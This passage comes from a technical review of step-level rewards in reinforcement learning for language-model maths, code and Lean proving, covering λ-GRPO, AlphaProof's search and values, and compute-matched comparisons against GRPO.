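The original behaviour may not be a defect. The policy gradient is an average over the model's responses, so a step that appears in three quarters of them should count three times as much as one that appears in a quarter. Dividing by the count gives rare steps more influence than they have in the true gradient. This biases the gradient, but it may help the model find good solutions that start with an opening that usually fails.

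A small experiment fits this explanation. A model chose a path through a tree with sixteen endpoints. The best path earned a reward of 1, the other paths that began with the same move earned −1, and the remaining paths earned 0.7. By the end of training, models trained with GRPO never took the best path, while those trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time.

On five maths benchmarks, λ-GRPO had a higher average than GRPO in three of four comparisons. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. The first gap is partly due to a poor GRPO run, which lowered the model's average from 51.8% before training. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the averages are noisy.

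### AlphaProof: values in an interactive prover

In Lean, two partial proofs that use different sequences of tactics may leave the same hypotheses and the same goal, and whatever proves the goal after one will prove it after the other. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, takes advantage of this. It proposes a tactic, lets Lean run it, and reads the resulting goals before continuing, instead of writing a whole proof and then submitting it to Lean.

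AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the current hypotheses and goals as input and outputs tactics to try and a predicted value. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so the value is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic splits the goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof takes the minimum of their values, so only the longest branch counts. If one branch needs 3 tactics and another needs 7, the value after the split is −7, whereas adding the branches would give −10.

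Hubert and colleagues prefer the minimum of the parts' values because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty, though they call the sum the more natural choice. Under the minimum, a split into 5 and 5 scores −5, better than the −7 for 3 and 7, whereas both score −10 under the sum. But the minimum does not count the work in the shorter branches, so a split into 7 and 7 scores the same as one into 7 and 1.

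The value guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. Each node of the tree is a Lean state and each edge is a tactic. From the theorem, the search moves down the tree by repeatedly picking the tactic $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

The first term is high for tactics that seem to leave only a short proof to complete. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a value of −3 would give 0.81 and −8 would give 0.48. The second term is high for tactics that have a high probability under the network ($\pi$) but that the search has rarely tried ($N$ counts the tries). The factor $c$ sets the amount of exploration, and $\tau$ adjusts how strongly the network's probabilities influence the search.

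When AlphaProof's search reaches a state it hasn't expanded, the network proposes several tactics and Lean runs them. AlphaProof discards the tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same state, ignoring differences in the names and order of hypotheses. It then uses the network's value for the new state to update the estimates along the path back to the theorem. The network proposes additional tactics for frequently visited states, so the search considers more options where the proof looks promising.

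At a split, the search has to prove every subgoal, so it replaces $Q$ with $1-Q$ to favor the harder ones. If one branch needs 3 tactics and another needs 7, it tends to work on the longer one first, because proving the easy branch doesn't help if the hard one can't be proved.

The search must be able to return to any earlier state. AlphaProof saves and restores Lean states, so it can leave a branch after twenty tactics and resume another without rerunning the tactics that led there. It never has to commit to a tactic, and it keeps a single search tree for the whole proof attempt.

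Free text can also be resumed, as VinePPO does by giving the model the prefix again, but no checker then rejects invalid steps, lists what remains to be proved, or confirms that two different arguments have reached the same point. Every new sentence creates a new prefix, and a branch usually has to be finished before it can be judged. In Lean, the current goals contain everything that matters for the rest of the proof, so the value network doesn't need the earlier steps.

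Few Lean problems existed to train on, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The translations took about another 100,000 TPU-days.

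AlphaProof trains its network without a policy gradient, by teaching it to imitate the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that the search finds and to predict how many tactics remained at each point. Because failed attempts don't enter the training data, the predicted value is a better guide to a proof's length than to whether a proof exists, a limitation it shares with LeanProgress. The reward of −1 per tactic affects the network only indirectly, by steering the search towards short proofs for it to imitate.

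The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The Olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | MiniF2F | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

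For the result in the last row, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and continued training on them. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, each after two to three days.

Training also made the search more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem, while early versions solved fewer even with far more steps. Better tactic suggestions and better values both contribute to this improvement, so we can't tell from this result how much of it came from the values.

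## What the gains are worth once compute is counted

Most experiments compare step rewards with outcome rewards after the same number of updates, which does not account for the extra compute that step rewards require. If a method generates ten times as many tokens per update, the fair comparison is with ordinary GRPO trained on ten times as many responses. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues made this comparison for step rewards based on sampled continuations.

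The researchers trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in 1,668 runs that took 1,468 GPU-hours. They tested step rewards on four of the models, all from the Qwen family. They wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, but in internal files rather than a public registry. The tasks were competition maths problems with numeric answers, and the score was the share of correct answers across eight attempts at each of 200 held-out problems.

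### Fifty updates against 584

Each run had a fixed budget of generated tokens, and the continuations counted towards it even though the model never trained on them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the budget was 12.25 million tokens, enough for 584 updates of ordinary GRPO. Generating four continuations from each of five cuts used 91% of the tokens, so the model got only 50 updates.

After the same number of updates, the step reward led GRPO by 1.5 points. After the same number of tokens, it trailed by 14.3. Equal tokens is a harsh standard, because a GPU generates tokens in large batches faster than it can train on them. The step-reward runs used up their tokens in 0.14 hours, and the GRPO runs took 0.43. But even when Singh and colleagues stopped GRPO at 0.14 hours, it led by 7.8 points. (They had planned the equal-token comparison in advance, but not the other two.)

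They then repeated the experiment with twelve new runs per method and fewer continuations. The last three columns show the step reward's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

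One continuation per cut helped each update about as much as four did. Randomness in the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the update's average squared size, so extra continuations could remove little noise.

Part of the gap comes from the 380-token limit on responses. The untrained model hit this limit in 73% of its attempts, so much of the early learning was learning to finish within it. In the repeat experiment, GRPO's 599 updates reduced that share to 22%, while 50 updates with four continuations per cut left it at 67%. With a limit of 768 tokens, the equal-token deficit shrank from 14.3 points to 6.6. The three Qwen3 models, which also had the longer limit, had deficits of 8 to 10 points, from three runs each.

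### Critics and reused samples

The fairest test is probably a preregistered one that used the longer limit and gave every method as much training time as GRPO took to use up its token budget. Each method had eight runs.

| Method | Lead over GRPO at equal time |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style, four updates per batch | −1.1 |
| Training on the continuations too | −5.2 |

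The result for one continuation is compatible with no difference, since its 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +0.5. The continuations could also be used for training instead of being discarded. In a small pilot, reusing samples raised the step reward's accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens, but each update took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO.

The VinePPO-style result is less favourable than the original VinePPO results. But the original method sampled at every reasoning step and started from models fine-tuned on the task, and its time savings were measured against PPO, not GRPO. Singh and colleagues adapted the method to their own training setup, so a faithful reproduction might do better.

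A critic needs no continuations, and the one in this study was a simple linear model that predicted success from the language model's internal activations. At equal tokens, subtracting its prediction from the outcome scored 0.7 points above GRPO, though this lead appeared only at the final evaluation. Rewarding changes in the prediction scored 0.4 points below GRPO. Fitting the critic made training take 23% to 24% longer, and at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

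### When the gradient looks right

Checking whether a step reward's update points in the direction that raises accuracy takes less compute than a training run, but a reward that passes this check can still lower accuracy when used in training. The reward from sampled continuations passed, as described earlier. In a separate set of runs with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues added this reward to GRPO's advantage with different weights. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO's with a low weight but ended 12.4 points lower with a high weight.

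In the high-weight runs, accuracy dropped from 25% to 12% even though the cosine similarity with the reference gradient never fell below 0.969. The model's choices also became much more random, and it drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with the low weight. This looks like over-optimization, which cosine similarity can't detect because it measures direction and not how far training moves the model.

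A second test takes noise and cost into account. If $u$ is the update and $\hat h$ is an estimate of the gradient of accuracy, the efficiency of the update is

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The ratio's numerator is large when the update points in the right direction on average, and its denominator is large when the update is noisy. The ratio is proportional to the largest expected gain from a single plain gradient step. With four continuations per cut, the step reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but 0.145 times as efficient per token.

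This test ranked one, two and four continuations correctly. To predict actual accuracy, Singh and colleagues assumed that a method with half of GRPO's efficiency per token learns half as fast. The predictions were too high for all five rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. These errors are small next to a deficit of 14 points, but they are as large as the gains a good step reward might bring. The test describes one ideal training step from the untrained model, whereas actual training takes hundreds of steps of a fixed size.

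### Choosing problems instead

The same study tested using a little compute to choose better problems. Before each update, a critic predicted how often the model would solve each of 24 candidate problems. Training then used the six with predicted success rates closest to 50%, plus two random ones. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

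The selection raised the share of groups with both successes and failures in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose only in some, mostly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates. Step rewards are attractive mainly because they can get a signal from groups in which every response fails, but these results show that getting a signal from more groups doesn't guarantee a better model.

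Discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward and sampling again, as DAPO does, lost 1.8 points at equal tokens, because the discarded responses count towards the token budget. Changing the learning rate gave much of the benefit of choosing problems without extra compute. Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the selection method when it started at twice the learning rate (and, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the rate also decayed).

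### What changes with a compiler or Lean

The large losses in this study came from generating continuations, which a checker doesn't require. According to Kim and Yun, scoring Lean tactics adds almost no work to the outcome check. If so, an equal-update comparison in Lean is already close to an equal-compute one, and the loss of 14.3 points is little evidence about Lean.

The equal-update results are more relevant, and they suggest that step rewards as informative as sampled continuations would add 1 or 2 points in this setting if they required no extra compute. A checker's verdicts are usually less informative, since a line can be valid without helping to solve the problem. But they are exact, and might help more on long programs than on short maths answers.

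Of the execution-based studies, Kaduri and colleagues' drawing experiment comes closest to an equal-compute test. The step rewards kept most of their lead even when rendering time was counted. This is good evidence that execution can be worth the compute it uses when it shows how close an unfinished program is to its goal. Ordinary Python functions and Lean proofs don't provide such a measure.

For ordinary code, Kumar and colleagues gave their trace comparison and GRPO the same number of sampled programs. Their method took 18% longer, partly because a second language model has to read the traces. It's unclear how much GRPO would have improved with the extra time, but its whole training run had added only 0.4 points on HumanEval, so another 18% probably wouldn't have closed the 3.1-point gap. Methods that label lines by completing programs are closer to those Singh and colleagues tested,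 although they can spread the compute over many uses by training a PRM once and reusing it.

### Does step feedback save data in theory?

Step-level feedback could also be valuable because it lets a model learn from fewer examples. Two theoretical results seem to disagree about this.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of attempts in which only the total reward of each attempt is known. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible:

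$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $R$ is the attempt's total reward, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. If two attempts differ in only one step, any difference in their totals must come from that step, and with enough varied attempts the regression can separate the steps' contributions. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. With $N$ attempts, the error in the estimated performance of a new policy is, up to a constant, at most

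$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. In their bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of attempts needed by eight.

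The coverage condition is also hard to satisfy for text. If the state is the whole prefix, the last state and action make up the entire response, so the data must cover complete responses and $C$ can be enormous. The condition is easier to satisfy in Lean if the state is the list of open goals, because many sequences of tactics lead to the same goals.

A second result concerns training with a verifier or with sampled continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that changes in any policy's chance of success (its advantages) are a safe step reward, but that the chance of success itself may not be. For example, suppose that a reference model solves a problem half the time, and compare two three-step attempts:

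| Attempt | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks good, then fails | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Looks bad, then succeeds | 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |

Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can favour a failed attempt over a successful one. Rewarding the change in that chance favours the successful attempt, because the changes add up to the outcome minus the starting chance, as in potential-based shaping. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' argument for rewarding progress.

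On the other side, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, derives a gap. The task is to train a judge that decides whether a chain of $n$ reasoning steps reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, a judge trained only on final outcomes needs more examples than one trained on step labels, by a factor of order

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}$$

which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The idea is that a learner who sees only the outcome has to search for the step that went wrong. The result assumes "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently. That is almost always true of language models. In an experiment on MATH, where solutions averaged about 14 steps, Guo found a ratio of 4.8.

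The proof is less convincing than the experiment. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the error bounds in the main chapter imply that outcome training has about 1.5 times the error of step training, which is far from the 6.7-fold difference in data given by $n/\ln n$. The bounds in the appendix are weaker and are compatible with no gap. The factor $n/\ln n$ is better treated as a conjecture with some experimental support.

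Even if Guo's result is right, it doesn't contradict that of Jia and colleagues. They ignore polynomial factors, so their theorem allows a gap of $n/\ln n$, which is smaller than $n$. They also study a different problem. Their learner uses recorded attempts to find a good policy and needs the data to cover the relevant states, while Guo's learns to judge reasoning from labelled examples. Guo says that the saving transfers directly to reinforcement learning with step rewards but doesn't prove it. Lean already checks without error whether a proof is correct, so a prover doesn't need to learn to do this from examples.

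### How large the published gains are

Neither theory predicts how much a given checker will help. The table compares the gains that experiments found from signals produced by running code or checking proofs. Except in the last row, each gain is an increase in the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Signal | Test | Gain in points | Gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTF | line in the error message | APPS | +0.04 | 2 of 5,000 |
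| StepCoder | lines that never ran | APPS+ | +0.6 | – |
| Kumar and colleagues | first difference from a correct run | HumanEval | +3.1 | 5 of 164 |
| Kim and Yun, STP-Lean | verdict on each tactic | MiniF2F, pass@64 | +1.3 | 3 of 244 |
| Kim and Yun, DeepSeek prover | verdict on each tactic | MiniF2F, pass@64 | +0.4 | 1 of 244 |
| *Leanabell-Prover-V2* | three features of successful proofs | MiniF2F, pass@32 | −1.2 to +0.8 | −3 to +2 of 244 |
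| Kaduri and colleagues | score of each unfinished drawing | SVG similarity, equal time | +4.3 | – |

Except for the drawing result, these gains are small enough for chance to matter. Singh and colleagues compared each of their two critics with GRPO in 24 pairs of runs, and the resulting intervals imply that the gap in a single pair has a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.7 points. The figure may differ for a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters, but if it is similar, one pair of runs can't distinguish a gain of 1.3 points from luck. In the same study, a gain from choosing problems appeared in six runs on Qwen3-1.7B but vanished in eighteen new ones.

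Kim and Yun's results are at least consistent. Across two provers, two benchmarks and two numbers of attempts, their full method never scored below GRPO and led by 0.9 points on average. However, all eight comparisons appear to come from just two pairs of trained models, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent results.

The trace comparison has the largest gain among the methods for ordinary code and proofs, but its results are uneven. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the debugger with a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the HumanEval score rose by 1.6 points but the MBPP score fell by 1.1, nearly as much as the method's 1.5-point lead over GRPO on MBPP. In their tests of rival methods on the same base model, RLTF scored 77.9% on HumanEval and StepCoder's masking scored 78.7%, both slightly below GRPO's 79.0%. CodeRL+, which also trains the model to understand how programs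 execute but doesn't locate faulty lines, scored 81.6%, less than one problem behind the trace comparison.

Tuning could also explain some of the differences. Singh and colleagues gained 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B just by doubling GRPO's learning rate, more than any gain in the Lean rows of the table. Kumar and colleagues needed a low learning rate to keep training stable when weights were concentrated on a few tokens. They used 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate that DeepSeekMath and CodeRL+ report. If they also used it for their GRPO baseline, the baseline may have learned more slowly than it could have.

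### Small models and leading laboratories

The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. The code and Lean models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and their starting scores left plenty of room for improvement. AlphaProof, by contrast, had solved 99.6% of MiniF2F by 2025. Kumar and colleagues expect their method to become more useful as models improve, because more of the failed programs will contain a single small mistake. That is plausible, but they tested only one model size, and the mistakes that remain in a stronger model's code may be harder to locate.

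Published work from large developers mostly favours simple rewards. DeepSeek-AI trained R1 for reasoning with rule-based outcome rewards and avoided process reward models. For *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Kuaishou's researchers tried rewards built from Lean's detailed feedback but went back to pass or fail. They also trained only on theorems that their model proved in one to four of eight attempts, much like the problem selection that worked for Singh and colleagues. ByteDance's researchers, however, reported gains from line-level rewards in 2024. AlphaProof also counts every tactic, but it uses the count to guide a search and then imitates the proofs it finds.

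These accounts date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about how the leading laboratories train their models now. With far more compute, a company might find step rewards more useful on tasks that take hours, where a single outcome reward covers thousands of decisions, or it might get better results from more attempts with a simple reward.
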